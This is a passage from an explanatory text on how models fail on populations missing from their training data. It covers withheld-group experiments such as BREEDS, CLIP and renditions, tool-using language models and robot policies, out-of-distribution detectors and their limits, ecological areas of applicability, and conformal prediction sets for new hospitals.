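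A dataset split evenly between two sexes has a Hill number of 2.00 for sex even if every patient is an adult. This is a reason to publish the list of factors with their scores, since a single diversity score for the whole dataset doesn't show which factors were measured. A reader who sees sex and device on the list, but not age, can ask about age, and an auditor can check each entry against the clinic where the model will be used.

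Even a simple table of the description form's entries and their counts would have shown that cups were missing from the mushroom records before anyone trained a classifier. A forager could then have learned not to trust the model on mushrooms with cups.

But the form has no entry for a mushroom's age, although a death cap's smell changes as it grows older, so no table built from the form could show whether the records include young specimens. PadChest similarly records the scanner's manufacturer but not the reconstruction algorithm, which can differ between devices of the same make. A dataset could appear to have complete coverage because it contains every listed combination of scanner, sex and age, even if one algorithm produced all its images.

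## Experiments that withhold part of the variation from training

A coverage measure can list what a dataset lacks, but it does not show how badly a model will do on the missing cases. Researchers can measure that by removing a group from the training data and testing the finished model on that group. They can also change the amount or variety of the remaining data to see which of the two makes up for the missing group.

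### Withheld breeds and species

Santurkar and colleagues built the BREEDS tests in 2020 from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes. They grouped similar classes into broader ones, such as "bear" or "car", and randomly split the original classes in each group between training and testing. The model therefore trains on every broad class but is tested on subpopulations absent from its training data. In one test, Living-17, the training bears are sloth bears and American black bears, and the test bears are polar bears and brown bears. In another, Non-living-26, the model learns "car" from racing cars and Model Ts and then has to recognise police vans and ambulances as cars.

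The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network of the time. The number in each test's name is how many broad classes it has.

| Test | Familiar subpopulations | Withheld subpopulations | Withheld, after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

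Accuracy fell by 29 to 46 percentage points. The lowest accuracy, 41.8%, was still about ten times what guessing among 26 classes would give, so the network carried over a good deal of what it had learned.

Santurkar and colleagues gave the same task to people to check whether the drop might reflect an unreasonable task, since photographs of black bears need not reveal that polar bears belong with them. Each person saw example pictures from two broad classes, without the class names, and sorted new pictures into those classes. People did only slightly worse on the withheld subpopulations, and for Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. On the same two-way choices, the best network did better than people on familiar subpopulations but worse on withheld ones. However, the people had presumably seen polar bears before, and hiding the class names cannot remove that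 knowledge. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the classes make visual sense, but weaker evidence that people generalise better from the same examples.

The early layers of a network turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer weights those features to give each class a score. Santurkar and colleagues retrained only the last layer, using labelled images of the withheld subpopulations, and recovered between 58% and 81% of the lost accuracy (last column of the table). The networks had apparently already learned most of the features that identify a polar bear as a bear, but weighted them wrongly. However, this retraining requires labelled examples of the missing subpopulation, and the retrained networks still did worse than networks trained on those images from the start.

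Changes to training that needed no such examples helped much less. Erasing random patches of the training images, or slightly altering the images to cause errors, raised the share of accuracy retained by at most a few percentage points. The choice of withheld groups mattered more, with accuracy falling further when Santurkar and colleagues withheld subpopulations only distantly related to those in training.

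### Drawings in web-scale data

ImageNet's training set has about 1.3 million images. Later models learned from hundreds of millions, which might leave few kinds of picture unseen. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, is the best-studied of these models. It learns from pictures and their captions on the web, and it classifies a picture by finding the class name that matches it best. CLIP does well on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's classes on which most models trained on ImageNet's photographs do poorly. This may be because CLIP learned something more general than those models did, or because its training data included drawings.

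The web data contain drawings very similar to the test drawings. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of the test drawings have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy was up to 69% on drawings with a duplicate in the training data and 35% on drawings with no similar counterpart.

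They then removed the look-alikes and retrained CLIP. They started with 201 million images from a thinned-out version of the web collection and ImageNet's training set. For each test drawing, they found the most similar image in ImageNet and deleted every web image that was more similar to the drawing. This removed 8.3 million images and left a training set no closer to the test drawings than ImageNet is. Accuracy on the drawings fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. Among models trained on ImageNet alone, accuracy on photographs predicts accuracy on drawings fairly well, and a model as good as this one on photographs should get about 14% of the drawings right. The retrained CLIP still did far better than that, so look-alikes explained only a small part of its advantage.

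A year later, much of the same group removed drawings of every kind. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous cases. Renditions are drawings, paintings and other pictures with flat or simplified textures. Classifiers trained on these labels sorted the rest of the collection, and the researchers kept the 57 million images that they could most confidently call natural. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two kinds. They then trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images each:

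| Training images | Accuracy on natural test images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing renditions from CLIP's training data did not reduce its accuracy on natural images, but cut its accuracy on renditions by more than half. The researchers also divided the accuracy of the model trained only on natural images by that of the model trained on a random sample. The ratio was around 1.0 or higher on the natural test sets and about 0.4 on most of the rendition sets. It hardly changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so within that range, more natural images did not make up for the missing renditions. The researchers expect the same at larger scales, but they tested only this pair of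 domains, and web collections now hold billions of images.

Removing look-alikes lowered CLIP's score by only about 5 points, compared with about 22 for removing renditions, because the 2023 pruning left many renditions in the training set. The 2024 team ran their classifiers on a 2023 training set pruned against six test sets at once and found that at least 6.4% of it still consisted of renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before any pruning. If a test picture was a drawing of a dog, the pruning removed the drawings most like it but left drawings of other things, such as cats and chairs. A model could learn from those how drawing changes the look of an object, and from photographs what a dog looks like. CLIP therefore needed drawings in its training data, but not ones that closely resembled the test pictures.

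In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues left open whether CLIP combines the two in this way. In the later study, they found some evidence that it does. When they added renditions to training sets of natural images, the models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

The natural-only model's 17.8% is also well above guessing in tests with hundreds of classes, so some of what it learned from photographs did apply to drawings. The true figure could be a little lower, because the researchers set the classifier so that about 98% of the images it accepted as natural were natural, which could leave around a million wrongly sorted pictures among the 57 million.

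### More images or more combinations

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) examines how many combinations of familiar features a model needs to see before it can recognise new combinations. The experiments use simple images with two controlled factors at a time, such as colour and shape. If each factor has $n$ values, there are $n^2$ combinations. The training data contain $k$ combinations for each value, and the test uses all the others. The network has to identify the value of both factors in every image.

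A training set with three shapes and three colours might show each shape in only one colour, so that every square is red, every circle blue and every triangle green. Uselis and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on data paired in this way. Even when they quadrupled the number of images, accuracy on the unseen combinations still dropped by 60 to 80%.

More images of this kind could hardly have helped, because a network that uses only colour gets both answers right, and another ten thousand red squares would fit the colour rule as well as they fit the correct one. The coloured digits posed the same problem, and the scanner shortcut in PadChest is a less extreme form of it.

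Networks still did badly on unseen combinations of colour and shape even when each colour appeared with two of the three shapes in training, so that colour no longer fully predicted shape. In one dataset of coloured digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78%. But in every dataset at least one factor carried over fairly well, and the drop was as small as 3% for the orientation of a shape.

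Training on more of the combinations greatly improved accuracy on the unseen ones. With fewer than 10% of the combinations in training, accuracy was no better than chance. With between a quarter and three-quarters of them, it reached 60 to 80%, and with more than that it exceeded 90% on most of the datasets. The same type of network had failed when it was given four times as many images.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Uselis and colleagues deliberately chose the version of each network that scored best on the test combinations, to give the networks the best chance of succeeding. The number of factors is a more serious limit. Three-quarters of a ten-by-ten grid is 75 combinations, which a developer could collect. For the scans described earlier, with ten factors of four values each, three-quarters would be about 786,000 combinations. Nobody has shown whether a model would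 need that many.

It might need far fewer if it represents images in the right way. In the networks that did well, the list of features for a red square was close to the sum of one list for "red" and another for "square". Where that holds exactly, simple arithmetic supplies a missing combination:

$$\text{blue circle} = \text{blue square} + \text{red circle} - \text{red square}.$$

Uselis and colleagues prove that an additive network needs only two combinations per value to classify all the rest, provided that the lists for different values are sufficiently independent. In a ten-by-ten grid, that is 20 combinations out of 100. But networks trained from scratch became strongly additive only after seeing more than about three-quarters of the combinations, which left few to predict.

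Pretraining, or earlier training on a large general collection, provides part of this structure. Uselis and colleagues took CLIP and other pretrained networks and estimated the separate lists from two combinations per value. In every dataset, the best network exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one factor. CLIP did best on colour, while DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions, did best on shape. Accuracy on other factors was much lower, and all the pretrained networks still improved when given more combinations. A hospital that adapts a pretrained model may therefore need less variation in its own data for some factors than for others, but would have to test each factor to find out which.

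### Language models with unfamiliar tools

In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared increasing the amount of training data with increasing its variety. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to solve tasks with tools (programs it can call, such as a web search or a drug database). In one series of experiments, they kept the number of training examples at 12,000 and widened the range of tools from finance alone to finance, medicine, biology and academic research. In the other, they used only two tools, for searching and reading web pages, and raised the number of examples from 12,000 to 48,000.

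They tested every version on nine outside benchmarks, which together give ten scores, each out of 100. The table shows the average of the ten and two of the individual scores, one for work in a simulated medical-records system and one for fixing software bugs.

| Training examples | Tools | Average score | Medical records | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 14.2 | 38.4 | 10.8 |
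| 12,000 in finance | 174 | 21.9 | 38.8 | 10.9 |
| 12,000 across four fields | 373 | 29.9 | 47.6 | 12.5 |
| 12,000 in web research | 2 | 21.5 | 22.9 | 4.4 |
| 48,000 in web research | 2 | 22.7 | 29.7 | 4.2 |

Training on a wider range of tools raised the average by 8 points, while quadrupling the number of examples raised it by about 1. After narrow training on 48,000 examples of web research, the model did worse on medical records and software than it had before any of this training.

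Part of the advantage could come from relevance, since the wider set includes medical and financial tools and some of the tests cover those fields. But relevance does not fully explain it. In another comparison in the paper, a model trained on 48,000 finance examples scored 16.5 on a financial analysis benchmark, while a model trained on 48,000 examples spread over all four fields scored 27.0.

The final model trained on the full range of tools and 48,000 examples, with a further stage of reinforcement learning in which it tried tasks and was rewarded for correct answers. It scored an average of 22 points higher than the original model across the nine benchmarks. Some training tasks were patterned on sample questions from three of those benchmarks, so these three were not fully withheld. Four others provided no sample questions and used sets of tools that were absent from training. On these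 four, the score rose from 2.0 to 34.0 for financial analysis, from 38.4 to 57.3 for medical records, from 10.8 to 18.3 for software and from 0.9 to 8.3 for a mixed test with 604 tools.

These gains show real transfer to unfamiliar tools. The two largest were in finance and medicine, the fields with related tools in training. Software engineering was not a training field, although the training tools included one for running code. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the size of the gains is only a rough guide to how well the skill transferred.

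### Robots with unfamiliar objects and rooms

In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot that has to grasp and lift a named object in a household scene. They started with a pretrained model that succeeded in about 30% of attempts and improved it by reinforcement learning on between 1 and 144 tasks, each pairing an object with a scene. They then tested two kinds of variety separately, using familiar objects in new scenes and objects absent from the training tasks.

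After practising a single task, the robot was worse at lifting unseen objects than before. As the number and variety of tasks grew, success rose by up to 58 percentage points over the original model in unseen scenes and by up to 39 points on unseen objects.

The gains depended on the training method as well as the data. They came from methods with a critic, a second network that estimates how well each possible action will turn out. When Korniak and colleagues instead trained the robot to imitate its own successful attempts, it transferred much less. With 64 training tasks, imitation lowered success on unseen objects by 10.6 points.

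Korniak and colleagues compared the two kinds of variety by adding either scenes for a single object or objects with one scene each. With eight training tasks, adding scenes worked better by 6.6 points when the test was a new scene, but adding objects worked better by 9.4 points when the test was a new object. Adding objects was more useful overall. It eventually improved on the original model in both tests, while even 16 scenes of one object brought hardly any improvement on unseen objects. The researchers suggest that a new object often requires a new way of grasping, whereas a new scene mostly changes what the robot sees.

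Results for individual objects support this. Success with forks and knives rose once the training tasks included spatulas, which need a similar grip. But after training on 144 tasks, the method with the best overall results lifted wine bottles in only 12% of attempts, well below the original model's rate. A method that left the original model unchanged, and used the critic only to choose among that model's proposed actions, reached 44%. A large average gain on unseen objects can therefore hide a loss on one of them, so a user who cares about that object would need to test it separately.

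Transfer also failed when tasks had little in common. In LIBERO, another set of simulated tasks, the held-out tasks often involve entirely different movements and goals from those used in training. Korniak and colleagues tested two of their methods there, with up to 64 training tasks, and neither improved on the original model's performance on the held-out tasks.

For the robot, "unseen" means absent from the reinforcement learning. The original model had already learned from a vast collection of robot data, which may well have included knives and bottles. Similarly, Qwen3-8B had learned from a great deal of text about medicine and software before Chen and colleagues trained it further. Both experiments are good evidence about which further training extends an existing skill, but much weaker evidence about populations that were absent from every stage of training.

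### Choosing what to withhold

Researchers need a name for a group and a way to find its members before they can withhold it. BREEDS used ImageNet's existing labels. Uselis and colleagues had a complete grid of combinations, and Korniak and colleagues had a list of 18 objects. In 2023 the CLIP researchers thought the boundary of renditions was too vague for a fair test, asking, for example, whether a tattoo counts as a sketch. They later had to label thousands of pictures before they could remove renditions.

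As with any grouped split, the result depends on which group is withheld. In BREEDS, withheld groups that were distantly related to the training groups were harder than closely related ones. Training in many rooms did little to improve performance on new objects.

Withholding part of one collection also tends to keep everything else about the data the same. Santurkar and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the drop in accuracy then has a single cause. Data from a new population often also comes from a different camera and setting and is labelled by a different person, and the drop from all these changes together could be larger.

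A developer can withhold only groups that the data contains. If the mushroom records named their species, a developer could leave out each of the 23 in turn and get 23 fair measurements of how well the classifier does on a new species of *Agaricus* or *Lepiota*. None of these measurements would show how well it does on mushrooms with a cup at the base, because no species in the file has one.

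## Tests of warnings for unfamiliar inputs

A developer who has no mushrooms with cups to test on could still try to make the classifier warn about them. A detector gives each input a separate score for how unfamiliar it is and sends inputs with high scores to a person.

The detector errors that matter most are missing an unfamiliar input that the model gets wrong, such as a death cap that Lumley's classifier labels edible, and rejecting an unfamiliar input that the model would have got right, such as the fly agaric. A detector that flagged every *Amanita* would recognise unfamiliar mushrooms perfectly, but it would discard the correct answer about the fly agaric.

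### Confidence, distance and density

The simplest detectors flag an input if the model's confidence, measured as its largest softmax probability, falls below a threshold. Developers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar test inputs pass. The goat that the earlier model labelled a horse with a probability of 0.94 would probably pass too. Softmax also discards the overall size of the raw scores, so scores of 1, 2 and 5 give the same probabilities as 11, 12 and 15. Some detectors therefore use the largest raw score, which is 5 in the first case and 15 in the second.

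A second family measures distance. The developer runs the training images through the network, keeps the list of features $e(x)$ that feeds the last layer, and computes the mean $\mu_c$ of these features for each class $c$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The score of a new image is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class mean:

$$s(x)=\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c).$$

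The covariance matrix adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3, an image 3 units from the nearest mean along the first feature scores 9, while one 3 units away along the second scores 1.

To build a density model, the developer fits a probability density $p(x)$ to the training inputs without their labels, often using a large neural network of the kind that generates images. The developer then flags new inputs whose density is low.

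### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no adjustment to these scores will make them reliable. Training rewards a classifier only for learning features that separate its own classes. Low confidence therefore means the classifier has trouble telling which known class an input belongs to, and a large distance means the input's features are unusual. Neither is the same as the input coming from a different distribution.

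They trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then gave it dogs. Nothing that separates cats from aeroplanes and trucks needs to separate cats from dogs, and the features of the dogs overlapped almost completely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance. (The AUC here measures how well the score ranks unfamiliar images above familiar ones.)

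A network with more classes has to learn more features, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. For comparison, they built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using labelled examples of both. Even the oracle misclassified some images when the unfamiliar ones came from classes similar to ImageNet's. A non-linear classifier, or one with access to the network's earlier layers, might separate more of the images, so Li and colleagues go a little too far in calling the remaining error irreducible. But a real detector has a harder task than the oracle, because it has no examples of the unfamiliar images.

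The real detectors did worse than the oracle partly because most features are irrelevant to any given unfamiliar class. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best distinguished the unfamiliar images, the AUC of the Mahalanobis detector rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But nobody could make that selection in advance. In one network, the combinations that worked best for new object classes made the detector worse at recognising photographs of textures and wildlife.

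Familiar ImageNet photographs often get low confidence when they show several objects, and confidence separated them from images of new classes with an AUC of only about 0.6. Many unfamiliar images got high confidence, a problem that also affects plankton classifiers. Across 14 networks and several confidence scores, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

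With error rates like these, most warnings are false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 100 inputs out of 10,000 are unfamiliar, the detector flags about 495 familiar inputs and at most 40 unfamiliar ones. At most about one warning in 13 is for an unfamiliar input, and at least 60 unfamiliar inputs get no warning.

### Why a better density model can be a worse detector

Density models also have this problem, even though they describe the training distribution directly. Li and colleagues show why with an example that uses a single measurement. Familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar values one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the exact density of the familiar values flags values far from 0, so it treats −2.5 as more suspicious than 2, although −2.5 is almost certainly familiar and 2 is more likely to be unfamiliar.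 Its AUC is 0.86, compared with 0.92 for a detector that flags high values. A density model can reproduce the second detector's ranking only if its mean is moved so far below 0 that it no longer describes the familiar values.

The same conflict appeared with ImageNet features. When Li and colleagues replaced the estimated covariance matrix with a cruder one, the model fit the familiar images less well but detected unfamiliar ones better.

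The right quantity for judging whether an input is unfamiliar is a ratio of two densities, $p(x\mid\text{unfamiliar})/p(x\mid\text{familiar})$. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend detectors based on this ratio as principled, although others had presented them as a patch for density models. To compute the numerator, someone has to guess the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, and a poor guess makes the ratio unreliable.

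### Attempts to repair the detectors

One way to build a warning is to train the network on examples of unfamiliar inputs. In outlier exposure, the developer adds images from other classes and trains the network to give every known class the same probability on them. In Li and colleagues' test, this improved detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the added photographs. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of the known classes in altered conditions, because the network had learned to give low-confidence predictions on unusual images in general, including those it could otherwise have classified.

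Another option is to add a class called "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class, because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

A developer can train several models on the same data, known as an ensemble, and flag inputs on which their answers differ. But the models agree more as the familiar data grow, and they may also agree on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested a single model that represented its uncertainty in a similar way, and it became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as they added familiar training data.

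Larger networks with broader training improved detection, but slowly. Even with the largest, a version of DINOv2, the oracle had an error of more than 5% on classes similar to ImageNet's, and the best practical detector did worse.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), the most direct reply so far, largely accepts the argument and describes its own finding as complementary. It shows that some reported failures come from faulty tests. In one benchmark, the supposedly unfamiliar images included a class on which the model had been trained. The detector's AUC was 0.326, worse than chance, and rose to 0.911 under a corrected protocol. A poor benchmark score is therefore not always evidence against the detector, but this correction does not apply to the three-class experiment, in which dogs really were absent from the training data.

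### Unfamiliar inputs that the model gets right

Li and colleagues count every unfamiliar input that passes as a failure, but a user is harmed only if the model is also wrong. Suppose the model is right on half of the 100 unfamiliar inputs above, and the detector flags 40% of each half. The usual measure records 60 misses. Of these, 30 are wrong answers that somebody may act on, and the other 30 are correct. Of the 40 inputs the detector flags, the model would have answered 20 correctly.

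In one of their tests on text, for example, they took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and gave it SNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs. At the usual threshold, more than 95% of the new pairs passed as familiar. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may have judged many of the new pairs correctly, and a detector that rejected them all would have made the system less useful.

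*TrustLoRA* (2025) therefore defines the goal as failure detection, which means accepting an input if the model classifies it correctly and rejecting it if the model is wrong or the class is unknown. Confidence scores look somewhat better by this standard, because flagging a familiar but ambiguous photograph of several objects can be reasonable when the model could easily get it wrong. Confident errors remain as harmful as before. *TrustLoRA* also reports that detectors struggle to separate unknown classes from known classes photographed in new conditions, and this is where it is hardest to balance wrongly accepting inputs against wrongly rejecting them.

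Researchers disagree about how a model should handle known classes in new conditions. Li and colleagues would rather a model handle images from another hospital than flag them as different. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) responds that a change in conditions can make the task impossible even when the labels stay the same. For example, an X-ray may be so underexposed that nobody could find a small tumour in it, in which case the best output is a rejection.

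Developers could also try to predict a model's accuracy on a whole new population from unlabelled inputs, without measuring how familiar those inputs are. One method chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar test inputs scoring above it equals the model's accuracy on those inputs. For example, if a model is 90% accurate on familiar scans and 90% of them score above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If only 75% of a new hospital's scans score above 0.7, the method predicts 75% accuracy there. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. Most worked well on artificial changes, such as added blur or noise, but generally failed on natural ones, such as a new camera location or a different mix of people.

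### When detection can be learned

Experiments on particular detectors don't show whether another detector could do better. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study this question for detectors in general. Their learner gets samples of familiar inputs only and must then sort a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. It has a list of possible pairs of distributions, one familiar and one unfamiliar in each pair, but no information about which pair is the real one.

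Their no-free-lunch theorem uses a version of shattering. The list shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of dividing the set in two, some pair on the list makes the first part familiar and the second part unfamiliar. If the list shatters arbitrarily large sets, and includes every way of spreading probability over the same familiar and unfamiliar regions, then no fixed sample size can guarantee good detection for every pair. A sample of 100 contains at most 100 members of a shattered set of a million inputs. Each remaining input is familiar under some pairs that fit the sample and unfamiliar under other pairs that also fit it, just as the mushroom records fit both $f$ and $g$.

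A finite VC dimension is enough for learning in ordinary classification but not in detection, where Garov and Chaudhuri construct a list with dimension 1 on which every detector fails. It helps to assume something about how familiar and unfamiliar inputs lie relative to each other. The table distinguishes a weak guarantee, under which the learner eventually stops with a good detector but the number of samples it needs can't be known in advance, from a strong one with a fixed sample size.

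| Assumption | Weak guarantee | Strong guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap wider than $\tau$ separates them | Possible | Possible if the familiar region has a limited size |
| They never coincide, and the familiar or the unfamiliar density is smooth | Possible | Possible if the familiar region has a limited size |
| They never coincide, and the familiar region is convex | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
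| As in the row above, and the familiar inputs have a density | Possible | Impossible even if the familiar region has a limited size |

The learner that works under the gap assumption accepts an input only if no pair that fits the sample could make it unfamiliar. With a gap of $\tau$, it accepts everything within $\tau$ of a sampled case. For the five tumours of 4, 5, 9, 10 and 20 mm and a gap of 2 mm, the detector accepts sizes from 2 to 12 mm and from 18 to 22 mm, so it flags a tumour of 15 mm. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects familiar ones less often as the sample grows.

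The sample may have to grow exponentially with the number of measurements per case. If the familiar region is ten times as long as $\tau$ in every direction, filling it takes roughly ten cases when each has one measurement, but ten billion when each has ten independent measurements. The developer also has to know $\tau$ and choose a distance measure in which the gap exists. The dogs and cats had no such gap in the features of the three-class network. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed where they do because real data and common benchmarks have favourable properties of this kind.

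### The area of applicability

Ecologists use almost the same rule but take the threshold from the training data. They often fit a model to field measurements from a few dozen places and then use it to map a whole continent, including climates where nobody took measurements. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into Unknown Space?*, propose mapping the model's area of applicability alongside its predictions, meaning the area where the cross-validation error should hold on average.

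The calculation starts by scaling each predictor, such as temperature or rainfall, to a standard deviation of 1 and multiplying it by its importance in the model. The dissimilarity index of a new place $k$ is then

$$\mathrm{DI}_k=\frac{d_k}{\bar d},$$

where $d_k$ is the distance to the nearest training point and $\bar d$ is the mean distance between all pairs of training points. In Meyer and Pebesma's example, the nearest training point is 2.46 away and the mean distance is 2.29, so the index is 1.07.

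To set the cut-off, they also compute the index for every training point, using only neighbours from other parts of the cross-validation split. The 2020 preprint put the cut-off at the 95th percentile of these values. In *waywiser*, Mahoney (2023) gives the rule from the published version, which is the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles).

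Suppose a model has one predictor, elevation, so scaling and weighting cancel out. Its five training plots are at 100, 200, 400, 700 and 1,100 m, and the mean distance between pairs is 500 m. The plots lie 100, 100, 200, 300 and 400 m from their nearest neighbours. Dividing these distances by 500 m gives indices of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The 25th percentile is 0.2 and the 75th is 0.6, so the cut-off is $0.6+1.5\times0.4=1.2$. A place at 1,500 m has an index of 400/500, or 0.8, and is inside the area. A place at 2,000 m has an index of 1.8 and is outside.

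Meyer and Pebesma tested the idea, with the earlier cut-off, on 972 simulated mapping tasks across Europe in which they knew the true value everywhere. The model's real error matched the cross-validation error on average inside the area, but was much larger outside it. In one task with 50 training points, the cross-validation error was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the real error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside. Disagreement among the model's decision trees, the usual warning sign, did not follow the pattern of the real errors, but the index had a correlation of 0.71 with them.

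The method had an advantage in the simulations, because the predictors determined the true value exactly, which left lack of coverage as the main cause of error. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between coverage and error in real tasks. They also note that a high index does not imply a large error, since the relation the model learned may still hold beyond the training data. The area of applicability therefore limits errors of the first kind but causes some needless rejections.

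The area of applicability also depends on how the developer validates the model. Meyer and Pebesma tested this with 500 training points clustered around 50 locations. Random cross-validation gave an estimated error of 0.021 and a smaller area, where the real error was 0.024. Holding out whole clusters gave an estimated error of 0.039 and a larger area, where the real error was 0.043. Each estimate was roughly correct within its own area.

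One isolated training point is enough to bring its surroundings inside the area. *The CAST Package for Training and Assessment of Spatial Prediction Models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends also reporting how many training points lie within the cut-off distance of each place.

A more serious difficulty is that distance becomes worse at revealing an unusual value in one predictor as the number of predictors grows. If $p$ independent predictors each follow a standard normal distribution, the squared distance between two random points averages $2p$. Its standard deviation relative to that average is $\sqrt{2/p}$, which is 100% for two predictors and 4.5% for a thousand, so with a thousand predictors all pairs of points are about equally far apart. Adding a difference of five standard deviations in one predictor raises a typical squared distance from 4 to 29 when there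 are two predictors, but only from 2,000 to 2,025 when there are a thousand. In the second case the distance itself grows by 0.6%, which is far too little to notice.

Weighting the predictors by importance helps because it shrinks most of the irrelevant ones, although Meyer and Pebesma admit that it lacks a formal justification. However, the weights come from the training data, so a predictor that is decisive elsewhere can get little weight. The mushroom's cup is an extreme case, because its entry has a standard deviation of zero in the records. An analyst could not scale it and would have to drop it, so a death cap would have the same index with or without its cup.

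### Prediction sets for a new group

Conformal prediction replaces the warning with a set of answers that contains the correct one with a stated probability. The set is larger when the case is uncertain. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) extended the method to new groups, such as patients from a hospital that supplied no data. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) developed the version described here.

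The hospitals must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and any of them could equally well have been the new one. The patients within each hospital must be exchangeable too. The developer fits a model on some of the hospitals, keeps $K$ others for calibration, and records the size of the model's error for each calibration patient. The prediction set for a new patient is the model's prediction plus or minus a threshold $T$ taken from these errors.

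The smallest usable $K$ follows from a short argument. Suppose first that each hospital contributes one patient. With the new patient there are $K+1$ errors, and by exchangeability each is equally likely to be the largest. The new error therefore exceeds all $K$ recorded ones with probability $1/(K+1)$, if there are no ties. Nothing in the assumptions limits how far it may exceed them, so the highest threshold that the data can justify, short of infinity, is the largest recorded error. To keep the probability of a miss at or below $\alpha$, the developer needs

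$$\frac{1}{K+1}\le\alpha,\qquad\text{or}\qquad K\ge\frac1\alpha-1.$$

A 90% set requires at least nine hospitals, a 95% set at least 19 and a 99% set at least 99. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer.

More patients per hospital do not reduce the number of calibration hospitals needed. Lee and colleagues give each calibration hospital a total weight of $1/(K+1)$, divide it equally among its patients, and put the remaining $1/(K+1)$ on an infinite error that represents the new hospital. The threshold is the smallest value with at least $1-\alpha$ of the weight at or below it. The calibration hospitals together have a weight of $K/(K+1)$, so the threshold is finite only if $K/(K+1)$ is at least $1-\alpha$, the same condition as before. Fitting the model requires additional hospitals, so a developer who uses half for fitting and half for calibration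 needs 18 in total for a 90% set and 198 for a 99% set.

With few calibration groups, the sets also tend to be wider than necessary. In simulations with an 80% target, Lee and colleagues' sets contained the correct answer 85.5% of the time with ten groups and 81.3% with 50.

The guarantee is an average over the random draw of hospitals. If the sets always contained the right answer in 90 of 100 hospitals and never did in the other ten, a 90% guarantee would hold but be worthless to a patient in one of those ten. The argument above relies on the new hospital being as likely as any other to have the largest error, which is no longer true once somebody picks a particular hospital. For example, a children's hospital that developers choose because its patients differ from those at all the other hospitals is not exchangeable with them. The guarantee based on the domain shattering dimension also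 requires a random draw of hospitals.

A clinic usually has a few cases of its own before it relies on a model, but Lee and colleagues' method cannot use them. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a method that can. The new group has only a fixed number $o$ of cases so far, whereas the other groups have their full numbers, so the groups are no longer exchangeable. Mallick and colleagues therefore choose one of the larger groups at random, drop it from the calibration data and assign its size $N$ to the new group. About half of the new group's cases then help to adapt the model to that group, and the rest join the calibration data. Only the cases still missing count as infinite errors.

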